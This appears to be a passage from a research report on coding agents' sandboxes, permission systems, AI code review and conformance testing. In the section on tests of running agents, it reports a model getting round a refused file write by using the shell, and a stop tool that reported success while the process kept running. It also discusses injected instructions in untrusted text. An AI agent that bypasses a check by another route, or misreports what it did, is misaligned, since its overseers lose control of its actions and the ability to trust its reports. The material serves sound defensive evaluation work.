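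The "elevated" design needs administrator rights once, during setup. Codex creates separate local user accounts for its commands, and Windows Firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. OpenAI needed separate accounts because a firewall rule could not otherwise single out the sandboxed commands. A rule against Python, for example, would also have blocked the user's own Python programs. The elevated design was the current one when Wiesen's account appeared, which *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) dates to 13 May 2026. OpenAI's documentation still lists both designs as settings, so a claim that Codex has no network access on Windows should specify the setting.

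Other branches deliberately omit Codex's own sandbox. Full-access mode uses no sandbox unless an organisation has set network requirements, and external mode leaves enforcement to a container. OpenAI says users can also write rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox.

Codex may also ask to run a command again with wider access after it fails. It guesses from the exit code and error text whether the sandbox caused the failure, and *Inside the Codex Sandbox* points out that it can miss cases, particularly when a tool fails silently. A wrong guess doesn't break the limit by itself, because a person or a reviewer model must still approve the wider access. The restated claim covers only unapproved actions under default settings, so none of these deliberate branches refutes it.

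### What stays outside

Codex's main process runs outside the sandbox. According to Agent Safehouse, it contacts OpenAI's servers for every model call and can also send usage data and error reports. It writes session transcripts, command history, logs and a database to the `.codex` folder in the user's home directory, which is separate from the project's `.codex` folder. The claim "no network access and writes only in the workspace" is therefore false for the program as a whole.

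Before its main code starts, Codex blocks debuggers, turns off memory dumps and removes environment variables that could make it load foreign code. These measures make the main process harder to tamper with, but they don't restrict what it can do.

Web search is another exception to the everyday meaning of "no network access". By default, the agent's commands stay offline, but OpenAI answers its searches from an index of web pages that the company maintains. Text from the internet can therefore still reach the model, and OpenAI advises users to treat it as untrusted. In full-access mode, searches return live results by default.

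Whether MCP servers are sandboxed is harder to determine, because Agent Safehouse gives two different answers. It lists MCP tools among the tools available to the model and says that all tool calls are sandboxed except in full-access mode. Elsewhere it says that only shell commands are sandboxed and that MCP servers start as child processes of Codex.

A child process inherits its parent's restrictions, but an MCP server's parent is Codex's main process, which has none. The server would therefore be sandboxed only if Codex wrapped it separately when starting it, as it does with shell commands. In its documentation, OpenAI applies the sandbox to "spawned commands" and gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. In another description, OpenAI writes that Codex "executes shell/file tools in a sandbox", whereas it "wires up" MCP servers under a common policy model.

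The *refactor* change shows that the component managing MCP connections has a record of the current sandbox policy. Having that record does not make the operating system enforce the policy on a server, though the code could give that impression.

MCP tools therefore run outside the sandbox, so the statement that all tool calls are sandboxed is wrong. The design makes practical sense because many of these tools need to reach a database or an issue tracker, and a ban on network access would make them useless. The approval system partly fills this gap by asking the user about calls labeled as having side effects. The restated claim still holds because it covers only commands, but a user who adds an MCP server should not assume that the sandbox limits it.

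### Which mode is the default?

Accounts of Codex also differ on its default mode. Teaching slides from UT Austin list workspace-write as the "fresh-install default", while some other guides list read-only.

Both are partly right, because the default depends on the folder. OpenAI explains that Codex checks at launch whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends workspace-write, with approval requests for anything beyond the sandbox. If it isn't, Codex recommends read-only, presumably because a bad edit would be harder to undo. Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

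The disagreement about the default mode matters little for the claim. Workspace-write keeps commands within the stated limits and read-only is stricter, so either default satisfies the claim. However, this answer comes from documentation. Agent Safehouse does not quote the code that chooses a mode at launch, so a reader confirming the default at the pinned commit would still have to find that code.

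### Three dated readings of the Linux sandbox

Three readings of Codex's source over eight months describe three different sandbox setups on Linux. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Landlock restricted file access and seccomp blocked network access. In February 2026, Agent Safehouse found that Codex also used Bubblewrap. By July, Barbaste and colleagues found that Bubblewrap was the main sandboxing mechanism and Landlock was a legacy fallback.

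AI probably wrote most of the November reading. Three days before it appeared, Willison (2025) explained in *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex* how he produces his published research projects. He gives a coding agent a question and leaves it to investigate and write a report, and a language model then adds a summary to the public collection. He wrote that he had not reviewed the reports in great detail and called them "slop", by which he means AI-generated content that nobody has reviewed before publication. The published summary also doesn't identify a commit.

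Even so, the reading appears correct. *Platform sandboxing details*, OpenAI's documentation from August 2025, names the same two mechanisms. This agreement is the main reason to trust the result, since the way it was produced gives little assurance.

Agent Safehouse's reading is better documented, with a commit and quoted code, although it doesn't state who did the analysis or whether they used AI. Its summary describes the Linux helper as combining Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp, but the function it quotes adds `--use-bwrap-sandbox` only when a setting is true, so Bubblewrap was conditional. Three weeks later, *codex-linux-sandbox*, the helper's description, still described Bubblewrap as behind a temporary feature flag, with the older Landlock arrangement as the default.

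The *refactor* change supports the same conclusion, because it deleted an automated test that had checked that the Bubblewrap flag was experimental and off by default. A new Linux user in February therefore almost certainly had the setup that Willison described in November. Agent Safehouse described a real feature as though it were on by default.

This affects the protected folders too. The same change removed a notice that listed keeping `.git` and `.codex` read-only among Bubblewrap's advantages over "Landlock alone", which implies that Landlock by itself did not do so. However, *codex-linux-sandbox* mentions "mount protections" alongside the older arrangement, so there may have been some other safeguard. The protection of these folders is clear on macOS at the pinned commit, but on Linux it is clear only with the Bubblewrap flag on.

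OpenAI made Bubblewrap the default on 11 March 2026, the date on the next version of *codex-linux-sandbox*. The helper first makes the whole file system read-only for the command, then makes the permitted folders writable, and finally makes the protected folders inside them read-only again. When network access is off and there is no proxy, the command also gets its own isolated network, and seccomp filters its system calls as a second barrier.

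Barbaste and colleagues examined release 0.144.1, from July, and their description matches the March change. Their reading differs from Willison's, but the two are consistent given their dates. They pinned a release of each system in their study and kept April snapshots for comparison. They do not mention any use of AI in their methodology section.

Secondary accounts can lag behind the code. In April, a month after the switch, *Inside the Codex Sandbox* still described Landlock as the main mechanism and Bubblewrap as the fallback, although the code at that time had them the other way around. It relied partly on other people's analyses and named no commit. In this small set of examples, the date and version of a reading of the code were a better guide to its accuracy than whether AI had produced it.

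The March change also made the claim depend on the host in a new way. According to OpenAI, Codex uses the first copy of Bubblewrap it finds on the machine or, if there is none, a bundled helper that needs the system's permission to create isolated environments. Codex shows a warning at startup if Bubblewrap is missing or if the helper can't create such an environment. OpenAI also warns that the sandbox may not work at all inside a Docker container that blocks operations the sandbox needs.

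### The verdicts

The code most firmly supports a much narrower claim than OpenAI's sentence. This claim covers a shell command that Codex, built from commit 26d9bdd, runs on macOS in workspace-write mode through the route that Agent Safehouse traced, with network access off and no approved exception. The command and its child processes cannot open a network connection, and they can write ordinary files only in the temporary folders and the project folder, apart from `.git` and `.codex`. The assumptions about the compiler and the operating system still apply, and running a command in the sandbox would be a useful further check.

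| Part of the claim | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| On macOS, commands in workspace-write mode write only in the workspace | Confirmed at this commit | The profile denies by default; the workspace includes temporary folders |
| On macOS, commands have no network access when the setting is off | Confirmed at this commit | The profile adds network rules only when the setting is on |
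| On Linux, the same limits apply | Confirmed with conditions | The host must support the mechanism, which changed in March 2026 |
| On Windows, the same limits apply | Confirmed with conditions | Only with the feature flag on, and the unelevated design's network limit is advisory |
| Every operating system has a sandbox in workspace-write mode | Refuted | Windows has none when the flag is off |
| `.git` and `.codex` are read-only in the project folder | Confirmed with conditions | Clear on macOS; on Linux, clear only with Bubblewrap on |
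| A new user starts within these limits | Confirmed with conditions | Documentation supports it for both possible default modes, where a sandbox is available |
| The sandbox limits reading to the workspace | Refuted | The default mode can read almost anywhere |
| The sandbox covers all tool calls | Refuted | MCP tools run outside it |
| The whole program stays offline and writes only in the workspace | Refuted | The main process contacts OpenAI and writes to the user's home directory |
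| A particular user's session has these limits | Not decidable from code | It depends on local and server-side settings, approvals and the host machine |

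## Comparative source-code studies and their error rates

A close reading of one agent's source code, such as the check of Codex CLI, doesn't show whether other agents have similar limits or how often such readings are wrong. Studies that compare the source code of many agents provide some evidence on both points. Two of these studies, from April and July 2026, together cover eighteen agents. Of two narrower papers from the same year, one compares general-purpose agents with operating systems, and the other measures how many defects AI reviewers find in agents' permission code.

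### Thirteen agents and one template

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of thirteen open-source coding agents, each at a pinned commit ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Rombaut started with 22 candidates and dropped those without readable source, including Claude Code, so the results may not carry over to closed agents, whose designs could differ systematically.

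For each agent, Rombaut filled in the same template, which covers nine aspects of the design, including where the agent runs commands. Every entry has three parts:

- The observation describes what the code does.
- The classification assigns that behaviour to a category and gives a reason.
- The evidence is a file and line number at the pinned commit.

This separation lets a reader accept an observation and still reject the classification. For example, Rombaut observes that Mini-SWE-Agent runs each command in a new shell process, and classifies this as a form of isolation. Readers can check the observation in the cited file. But a new process normally has the same access to files and the network as the program that started it, so most people would not call this a sandbox.

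The author relied heavily on AI coding assistants to navigate the code, trace calls and draft summaries of unfamiliar programs, then checked every AI-generated observation against the source before including it. The author recorded the uncertainty in the entry where the code was ambiguous.

| Where the agent's commands run | Agents |
|---|---|
| Directly on the user's machine | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
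| On the user's machine, in a new shell process each time | Mini-SWE-Agent |
| On the user's machine, with file snapshots for undoing changes | Cline |
| In an operating-system sandbox | Codex CLI |
| In a Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| File changes stay in memory until the end | Moatless Tools |
| The model cannot run arbitrary commands | Agentless |

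Only Codex CLI uses an operating-system sandbox. The other four interactive tools depend on rules, approval requests or the user's attention. In Aider, the user chooses which files the model may edit and reviews the changes. The five agents that use containers all come from work on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports that agents try to resolve without supervision.

Rombaut places all of these on a single scale from no isolation to full isolation, but that scale mixes prevention with repair. Cline's snapshots can restore a ruined file, but they can't undo a password leak. The abstract also lists execution isolation among the features on which agents converge, while the detailed results show no common standard among interactive agents. The agents converge on containers for unattended benchmark runs, so the abstract alone would mislead readers about the tools people run on their own computers.

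### What 296 rechecked claims measure

After finishing the analysis, Rombaut extracted 296 claims from it and checked them against the repositories again.

| Result of the recheck | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 267 | 90% |
| Corrected | 19 | 6% |
| Accepted as minor simplifications | 10 | 3% |

Most of the corrections concerned line numbers that had shifted. A statement about the code can still be true when its line number is wrong, so the share of substantive errors was probably well below 6%, though Rombaut doesn't say how many of the 19 were substantive. The simplifications included crediting one function with behaviour that two functions share.

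Rombaut attributes the shifted lines to changes in the code between the first reading and the recheck. This is slightly worrying, because line numbers in a pinned commit don't change, so the two readings can't have used the same version for those claims.

The 90% figure is also weak evidence of accuracy because Rombaut did both readings. Someone who misunderstood a function the first time will probably misunderstand it again, especially when going straight to the lines that seemed to support the claim. The recheck also covered only claims Rombaut had already made, so if the first reading missed a second route to the network, the recheck would not have looked for it. Rombaut acknowledges that self-verification is weaker than independent review, and rightly argues that the file and line references make independent review straightforward. A second reader's check of fifty randomly chosen claims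 would be better evidence than Rombaut's own check of 296.

The paper still contains errors. It gives OpenHands 70,000 GitHub stars in one place and 53,000 in another, and it gives the number of agents written in Python as ten, though its table lists nine. These errors don't concern permissions and may not have been among the 296 claims, but they show that mistakes can survive a careful recheck.

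### Eleven agents and their limits

Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven agents in July, including several that became popular only in 2026. For Claude Code, they had to use the leaked snapshot from March. According to their acknowledgments, they used Claude to help with the source-code analysis and the drafting, and they checked the findings against the code.

They give no line numbers because they expected any to be out of date by the time people read the paper. This avoids the most common error in Rombaut's recheck, but it makes each claim slower to verify, because readers get only a release number and usually the name of a module or function, and have to find the relevant code themselves.

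| Agent | Sandbox | Permission system |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Built in for macOS, Linux and Windows | Written rules, hooks and a reviewer model |
| Gemini CLI | Built in for macOS, Linux and Windows | Four modes, from read-only planning to approving everything |
| Claude Code | Optional | Hooks, then a classifier, then a question to the user |
| OpenHands | Container or remote machine | Several risk checks, of which the most severe verdict wins |
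| Mini-SWE-Agent | Container or Bubblewrap, if the user chooses one | Limits on cost, steps and time; optional confirmation |
| Hermes | None on the user's machine; can send commands to a container or another machine | Command rules, some of which hold even in full-access mode |
| Mistral Vibe | None | Rules for commands, files and web addresses; questions to the user |
| OpenCode | None | Command rules that allow most actions inside the project |
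| Aider | None | Optional confirmation |
| Pi | None, by design | No built-in approval of the model's actions |
| OpenClaw | None | Access scopes, with approval for some actions |

Two of the agents without a built-in sandbox are very large. Hermes, from Nous Research, has about 642,000 lines of code, and OpenCode has about 578,000. Their developers put effort into other safeguards instead. Hermes refuses twelve patterns of destructive command even in full-access mode. It reads the setting for that mode only at startup, so text that reaches the model later can't switch it on. Reading the setting only at startup is an attempt to meet Anderson's tamper-proof condition inside a permission system. Hermes also scans context files and add-ons for malicious instructions.

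Searching a repository for keywords can wrongly suggest that an agent is sandboxed. OpenCode's code, for example, uses the word "sandbox" for a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's but restricts nothing else.

### Pi's case against a partial sandbox

Pi, a deliberately small agent with an extensive system for add-ons, runs its built-in tools with the user's full access. Barbaste and colleagues report that Pi's developers defend this choice in their security documentation, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The developers also state that they cannot protect users from malicious instructions in a project's context files. Pi checks whether the user trusts a project before loading its extensions or settings, but the documentation states that this check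 isn't a sandbox. Users who want isolation can add it with an extension, such as one based on Anthropic's sandbox runtime or one that starts a small virtual machine.

The worry about false trust is reasonable. Even Agent Safehouse, which had traced Codex's code, wrote in one place that Codex's sandbox covers all tool calls.

Still, a partial sandbox can stop an ordinary accident, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, and its developers can document the gaps. Leaving isolation to extensions also leaves users who don't install one without any isolation. Pi's argument depends on how users interpret a partial sandbox, which neither comparative study measured. Pi's developer accurately claims no limit, which leaves outside checkers nothing to refute but does not protect the user's files.

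### Six agents that appear in both studies

Both studies include Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands, Aider, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent, so comparing them provides a small check that doesn't depend on authors checking their own work. They agree on four of the six, finding that Codex has an operating-system sandbox, OpenHands uses containers, and Aider and OpenCode have neither. Their findings aren't fully independent, because Barbaste and colleagues knew of Rombaut's paper and both studies used AI assistants to read code.

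The studies disagree most clearly about Gemini CLI. Rombaut lists its isolation as none, with commands running in a local shell, while Barbaste and colleagues describe a sandbox for three operating systems. The studies' different dates probably don't explain this, because Barbaste and colleagues' April edition already counted Gemini CLI among the agents with a sandbox on several operating systems, and Google's documentation lists macOS profiles and a container option.

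More likely, Rombaut recorded what happens when the user turns nothing on. The entry for Mini-SWE-Agent fits this explanation. It cites the code that runs commands locally, although Rombaut notes elsewhere in the paper that the agent can also use SWE-agent's Docker environments. If so, the two studies could both be right, because one reports what exists and the other reports what is on by default.

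However, Rombaut states that the taxonomy describes what each architecture can do rather than how it behaves in use. By that standard, "none" is wrong for Gemini CLI. The 296-claim recheck could easily have missed this error, because the local shell code is in the repository and finding the error required looking for something the entry didn't mention.

### Mistakes that a second edition uncovered

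Barbaste and colleagues had published an earlier edition in April covering eight of the same agents, and their July edition openly corrects it. The corrections are useful because they show what kinds of mistake a careful team makes:

- **A misidentified policy language.** The April edition presented Codex's command rules as TOML, a format for plain settings. They are in Starlark, a small programming language similar to Python, and always had been. This matters to a reviewer because a settings file is just data, whereas a program can compute its rules.
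- **An overstated mechanism.** According to the April edition, Mistral Vibe could apply an edit when the text in the file only approximately matched what the model had quoted. In fact, the code used approximate matches only to write more helpful error messages.
- **A correlation that failed.** In April, the two largest agents were also the two with sandboxes for several operating systems, and the authors suggested that size might explain it. Hermes and OpenCode, both new in July, are about as large and have no such sandbox.
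- **A missed feature.** The July edition notes that OpenClaw's memory add-on was already present in the release they had examined in April.

The mistake about Mistral Vibe concerns editing, but the same kind of mistake would be serious in a permission check. The authors found real code but misjudged its effect. A reader could similarly see a function that detects dangerous commands and assume that it blocks them, when it only logs a warning.

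The failed correlation is a different kind of error. The observations behind it may all have been correct, but two agents out of eight are too few to support a general rule. The July edition is also inconsistent about how strongly the April edition stated the correlation. In one passage the authors say they had asked whether the link was structural, and in another they say they had read it as structural.

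The July edition may contain a further, unacknowledged mistake. It lists Codex's reviewer model among the features that appeared between April and July, but Rombaut's April paper already describes that reviewer, which scores an action's risk from 0 to 100 and blocks the action if the score is above 80. The two April readings may have used different commits. If they didn't, the earlier edition omitted the reviewer by oversight, and the July edition wrongly presents it as a change in the software.

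These corrections don't give an error rate, because Barbaste and colleagues don't say how many April claims they rechecked. But most of the corrections are substantive, whereas most of Rombaut's concerned line numbers. One reason may be that Rombaut went back to a list of finished claims, while Barbaste and colleagues compared new versions of the code with old ones and added agents that could contradict their generalisations, which gave them more chances to notice that they had been wrong.

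### Which claims go stale

Barbaste and colleagues use the comparison of April with July to distinguish inventory claims from structural claims. Inventory claims include tool counts, version numbers and feature-table entries. Structural claims describe an agent's main parts, how its loop works, or technologies that none of the agents use. In their experience, inventory claims go stale in weeks, while structural claims last.

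The agents changed quickly. Codex grew from about 621,000 lines of code to 1.12 million in three months. In April, two of the four agents made by model companies had a read-only planning mode, and by July all four did. Over the same period, a second search and the addition of new agents did not overturn the finding that no agent's harness uses a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain.

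The evidence for the exact timing is weaker, because two snapshots three months apart can show that something changed within a quarter, but not that it changed within weeks. Structural claims are also less reliable than they seem. Three of the April edition's general observations needed substantial revision, including one about size and sandboxes that had looked structural. Some claims that now seem durable may also fail later.

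Most statements about permissions are inventory claims. A single release can change whether a sandbox is on by default, which mechanism it uses and which folders it protects. Codex's Linux sandbox changed twice in eight months. The statement that the sandbox covers only the commands Codex starts, not its main process, is closer to a structural claim. A comparative table of sandboxes therefore needs a version and date for every row, and even then it is best used as a guide to where to look in the current code.

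### Are agents like operating systems?

In a paper that appeared in May, Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems and asked whether agents follow a principle from operating-system security. They matched eight parts of an agent with eight parts of a computer system. For example, the model corresponds to the user, the harness to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the text in the model's context to memory.

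They divided general-purpose assistants into four types and studied the project with the most GitHub stars in each:

- OpenClaw, which has a very wide range of features
- IronClaw, whose developers made security a main goal
- Nanobot, which has a small code base
- NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment

All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, so a user's instructions appear alongside the contents of a web page or email. An operating system would keep the memory of a trusted program separate from that of an untrusted one. None of the four gives the file-access check its own privilege level. In the authors' case study, several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. They conclude that established operating-system techniques could reduce many of these weaknesses, but that some of what agents do remains insecure by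 design.

The study covers one project of each type, so a fault in Nanobot is weak evidence about other small agents. Two faults shared by all four projects, including the one whose developers put security first, are more likely to be general. The authors also mention that OpenClaw had received more than 100 entries, five of them critical, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities since November 2025. That count is harder to interpret because OpenClaw is one of the most popular projects on GitHub, and popular software attracts more people looking for flaws.

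The comparison with operating systems is weakest for skills, which are packages of instructions that show an agent how to do a task. The paper's table of correspondences lists skills as programs and calls them executable units, but its text explains that skills generally cannot be executed. A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model decides at run time which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it is used. A reviewer can work out what a program may do from its code, but can't determine from a skill's text what the agent will do.

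Pirch and colleagues said they left out coding agents because of tighter control over their environments. The July comparison casts doubt on that reason, since Aider, OpenCode, Pi and Mistral Vibe all run commands on the user's machine with no operating-system sandbox. The reason fits hosted coding assistants better, and the faults Pirch and colleagues found could well exist in coding agents too.

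Barbaste and colleagues list OpenClaw's safeguards, which include access scopes, rate limits and approval for browser actions. Even an accurate list of safeguards from source code can't show whether they work. Pirch and colleagues examined whether protections in OpenClaw and similar agents work, and found that several don't.

### How many defects does an AI reviewer miss?

All these studies rely on people reading code, often with AI help, and none of the figures so far measures what the readers missed. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, measured what AI reviewers missed by giving them files whose defects a person had already listed.

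The original experiment, run in June, used five files of roughly 160 to 220 lines from four open-source projects. Three deal with permissions: a table of commands from OpenCode, the code that handles approval requests in Hermes, and a check in the agent Goose that uses a model to decide whether an action only reads data. The other two are an instruction document and a module that scores how fresh an agent's memories are. A quality-assurance engineer recorded eight defects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed every file twice, once with a structured protocol covering four areas and once with a short request to find all design and security defects.

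In the first experiment, the model fully identified two of the eight defects with the protocol and none with the short request. But both reviews took place in the same session, and the grader knew which was which. Kwon repeated the experiment with separate sessions, blind grading and three passes over the files. This time the model found 6 of 24 possible matches with the protocol and 5 with the short request, or 11 and 8 if partial matches count. Kwon reports that the original contrast did not replicate.

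Under either prompt, the model fully identified only about a fifth to a quarter of the listed defects. It also made false claims. Kwon pooled the findings from the first run and had models from three companies grade them without being told their origin. The graders judged 8 of about 75, 7 of 69 and 14 of 69 findings factually wrong about the code, or roughly 10% to 20%. One false finding was that outside code could change OpenCode's command table, which is private to its own file. Kwon had cited that finding as a success before withdrawing it.

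A false-finding rate of 10% or 20% is tolerable when the goal is to refute a permission claim, because a person can check the cited lines to see whether the unguarded route exists. Missed defects matter far more when the goal is to confirm a claim. The existing figures therefore support using AI to search for counterexamples, but not relying on a single AI review to confirm complete mediation.

The list of eight defects is a serious weakness, though. One engineer compiled it, and that engineer was neither an expert programmer nor, as Kwon says later in the paper, independent of the author's team. Three of the defects concern the formatting or completeness of the instruction document, and most of the others concern untidy code. None is a way around a limit. The closest is an error handler so broad that it hides the cause of a failure, but in Kwon's example the code responds to an error by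 denying the request. A good security reviewer might have ignored several items on this list, so the low scores partly reflect what the engineer chose to record.

For a later test with better material, Kwon added eight files with publicly disclosed security defects and seven files from after the fixes, registered the plan in advance, and ran 184 reviews with a small and a large Claude model. The structured protocol found slightly fewer defects than a one-sentence instruction did, by 6 or 7 percentage points depending on how strictly the grader counted. The larger model's detection rate was about 17 points higher than the smaller one's when only full matches counted (95% interval 7 to 26), but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance when partial matches counted too.

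This test can't show whether structure itself is unhelpful, because the protocol ran to about 54 kilobytes and the alternative was a single sentence. The paper also reports only the differences between conditions. It leaves out what someone planning to review an agent's permission code would most want to know, which is the share of the disclosed security defects that each model found and how often the models raised false alarms about the repaired files.

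Kwon also ran ordinary static analysis, which searches code for known patterns without running it. Semgrep, a widely used tool, found nothing in the four code files. Ruff, which checks Python, flagged the broad error handler but couldn't detect that it hid the cause of the failure. A clean result from such tools therefore gives little reassurance about an agent's limits.

OpenCode's command table also appears in the July comparison, and the two papers describe it differently. Kwon calls it a permission allowlist and reports its omission of five common command-line tools as a significant defect. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the table determines how far an "always allow" answer extends. For example, always allowing `git commit` lets the agent make further commits but not run every Git command. If this is right, a missing entry affects only how broad a remembered approval becomes. That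 could still matter, but the missing entry wouldn't itself block or allow a tool. A reviewer would have to read the code that uses the table, as well as the table itself, to decide between the two accounts.

AI-assisted reviews can also be hard to reproduce, even when the reviewed code is pinned to an exact version. Three months after the original experiment, Kwon found that the same model identifier produced noticeably fewer findings per file. Prompt length explained part of the drop, but Kwon could not tell whether the company had changed the model behind the name.

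## Tests on a running agent

Reading an agent's source code gives a prediction about its limits, and a test on a real machine can show whether the prediction holds there. The test uses the installed program, the settings in force, the actual kernel and whichever fallback the harness chose at startup, all of which a proof from source code has to assume. For example, Linux kernels before version 5.13 don't have Landlock, and a repository doesn't show which kernel a user has. A test shows whether a forbidden write succeeds on the user's machine, but not which assumption was responsible for the result, so it is most useful alongside a reading of the code.

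### How a conformance test works

A conformance test compares a program's behaviour with a specification. For a sandbox, the specification is the policy, and the tester turns it into a list of permitted and forbidden operations. These should be harmless even if the sandbox fails, so the tester uses dummy files and a server set up for the purpose. A short list for Codex CLI on macOS, in workspace-write mode with network access off, could look like this:

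| Operation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Create a dummy file in the project folder | Succeeds |
| Create a dummy file in `/tmp` | Succeeds |
| Create a dummy file elsewhere in the home directory | Fails |
| Change a dummy file in the project's `.git` folder | Fails |
| Read a dummy file elsewhere in the home directory | Succeeds |
| Connect to the test server | Fails |
| Start a second program that tries the same connection | Fails |

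The tester first runs all seven operations without the sandbox to confirm that they succeed. Otherwise, a connection that failed because the server was down would look like one the sandbox had blocked.

Testers should try permitted operations as well as forbidden ones, because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass every test of a forbidden operation. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) therefore pairs its tests. One fails if the sandbox blocks a website on the allowed list, and the other fails if the agent reaches a website that isn't on the list. Another pair covers an allowed and a disallowed folder, but each of those tests combines creating, reading and updating files. For Codex, a tester should test reading and writing separately, because the default policy treats them differently outside the workspace.

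A log of system calls helps explain the results because it shows which error the kernel returned. For example, a write can fail because the folder doesn't exist, not because the policy blocked it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) gives some evidence that final outcomes alone are not enough. Shaw tested Oathpost, a permission layer that Shaw designed and that can check an agent's actions at four places. In one experiment, Shaw made a checkpoint drop an argument from each request. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision to allow or deny stayed the same, and only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the fault.

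*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) includes a conformance test in a benchmark that measures how well coding agents work under security restrictions. Before each agent starts, the software checks that every forbidden operation fails, tries some known ways around the restrictions, and confirms that permitted operations still succeed. If a required check fails, the software discards the sandbox and starts a fresh one, so nobody can mistake a broken sandbox for a failure by the agent. The expected errors are ordinary ones, such as the operating system's read-only file system error for a forbidden write.

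Correct enforcement can also make legitimate work impossible. Under the strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues used, 7 of the benchmark's 89 tasks had no permitted solution, usually because the instructions required writing to a folder that the policy made read-only. A tester should therefore judge each result against the policy, not by whether the agent finished its task.

When a result differs from the prediction, either the reader misunderstood the code or the machine differs from what the reader assumed. If a forbidden operation succeeds, the claim is false for that machine and configuration. Matching results support the claim only for what was tested. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. By this rule, a hundred file tests and no network test would leave "no network access" unsupported.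 The policy also limits what the tests can show, because a sandbox can work exactly as specified while software outside it later acts on files the agent wrote.

### Codex's commands for testing its sandbox

Codex lets users run a command of their choice inside its sandbox without involving the model. OpenAI documents one form for each operating system:

- `codex sandbox macos [COMMAND]`
- `codex sandbox linux [COMMAND]`
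- `codex sandbox windows [COMMAND]`

On macOS, the `--log-denials` option reports what the sandbox blocked. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (2026), users can omit the name of the operating system, and Codex then selects the sandbox mechanism itself.

The option `--permissions-profile` selects the policy, and a tester should set it explicitly. OpenAI lists built-in profiles called `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, but *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* (Vaughan, 2026) uses the name `workspace-write` in an example. If a tester used the read-only profile by mistake, every forbidden write would fail as predicted, but the permitted write in the project folder would also fail, revealing the mistake.

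Because the tester chooses the command, the model's behaviour can't affect the result. If `touch` cannot create a file outside the workspace, the model's training is not the reason. The test also needs no model calls, so it is cheap to repeat after an update.

Vaughan writes that the command runs exactly as it would in an agent session. That may be true of the sandbox, but the test skips the steps between the model's tool call and the sandbox. It would probably have missed the lost-wrapper flaw that Codex release 0.106.0 reportedly fixed, because the sandbox itself worked. Testing those steps too requires running the whole harness.

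### When the model never tries

A tester can try the whole harness by asking the agent to do something forbidden, but if the forbidden effect doesn't occur, the test doesn't show whether the harness stopped the action or the model never attempted it. Only stopping the action counts as enforcement, because a model that declines once could agree after an update, a differently worded request or a malicious instruction in a file.

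Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, separated the two explanations in experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each agent in a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, so the harness received the forbidden request even if a model would not have made it. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the actions for all three agents, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. They judged the results from the state of the container rather than the agent's own account, and counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action.

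One experiment tested whether an agent could reach an internal network address. In the scripted runs, a shell command reached it under all three harnesses. This was presumably in a full-access mode, since Codex's default sandbox denies commands network access. The real-model runs looked very different:

| Agent | Scripted shell command | Real model, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Reached the address | Reached it in all five |
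| Gemini CLI | Reached the address | Reached it in one |
| Claude Code | Reached the address | Never tried |

Someone who saw only the five Claude Code runs could conclude that its harness blocked the connection. Every run used the same model, so Li and colleagues think the difference probably came from each agent's standing prompt and tools, though they didn't test these factors separately.

A refusal by one tool can also mislead. In full-access mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the workspace, but its check did not cover the shell. In all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A tester has to check whether the forbidden effect occurred by any route, not just whether an error message appeared.

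Sometimes the model compensates for a check the harness lacks. When another program changed a file while the agent was working on it, a scripted shell write overwrote the change under all three harnesses. Real models kept the change in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or adding to its end. These runs show how the models behaved, but the harnesses would not have saved the other program's work if a model had overwritten it.

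*SandboxEval* (2025), a test suite for environments that run AI-generated code, focuses on whether the environment can safely handle code aimed at its sandbox. It contrasts this with earlier work, in which a model sometimes refused to run such code. Both the model and the environment are worth testing, but a refusal is evidence only about the model.

### Do documents and code predict behaviour?

Li and colleagues first analysed the agents' protections using documentation, published research and, where available, source code. They then tested 25 mechanisms from that analysis experimentally. Sixteen behaved as expected, seven needed a more precise description, and two were reclassified from missing to present but weak.

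These figures are encouraging for people who rely on documents and code, but they don't give a general accuracy rate. The researchers chose mechanisms whose behaviour the documentation left unclear, so they probably found more surprises than a random selection would have. They themselves also judged the original analysis and the test results.

The individual surprises are more informative. The researchers expected, based on the documents, that an agent resuming a saved session would restore its permissions. In the tests, the saved conversation and scheduled tasks returned but the permission mode did not. Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success in all five runs, but the process kept running each time. A reader who found the stop function and its success message in the code could well have missed this failure.

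The experiments also confirmed a documented claim that automatic reviewers fail closed, meaning that the agent blocks an action if the review fails. Li and colleagues sent five kinds of failed reply, including malformed text and a dropped connection, to Codex's reviewer and to the one in Claude Code's automatic mode. Both agents blocked the action with all five kinds of reply, after one to three minutes of retries. The researchers did not look for harmful actions that a reviewer would approve, so the result is little evidence of how well the reviewers judge actions.

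### Five sandbox products on one machine

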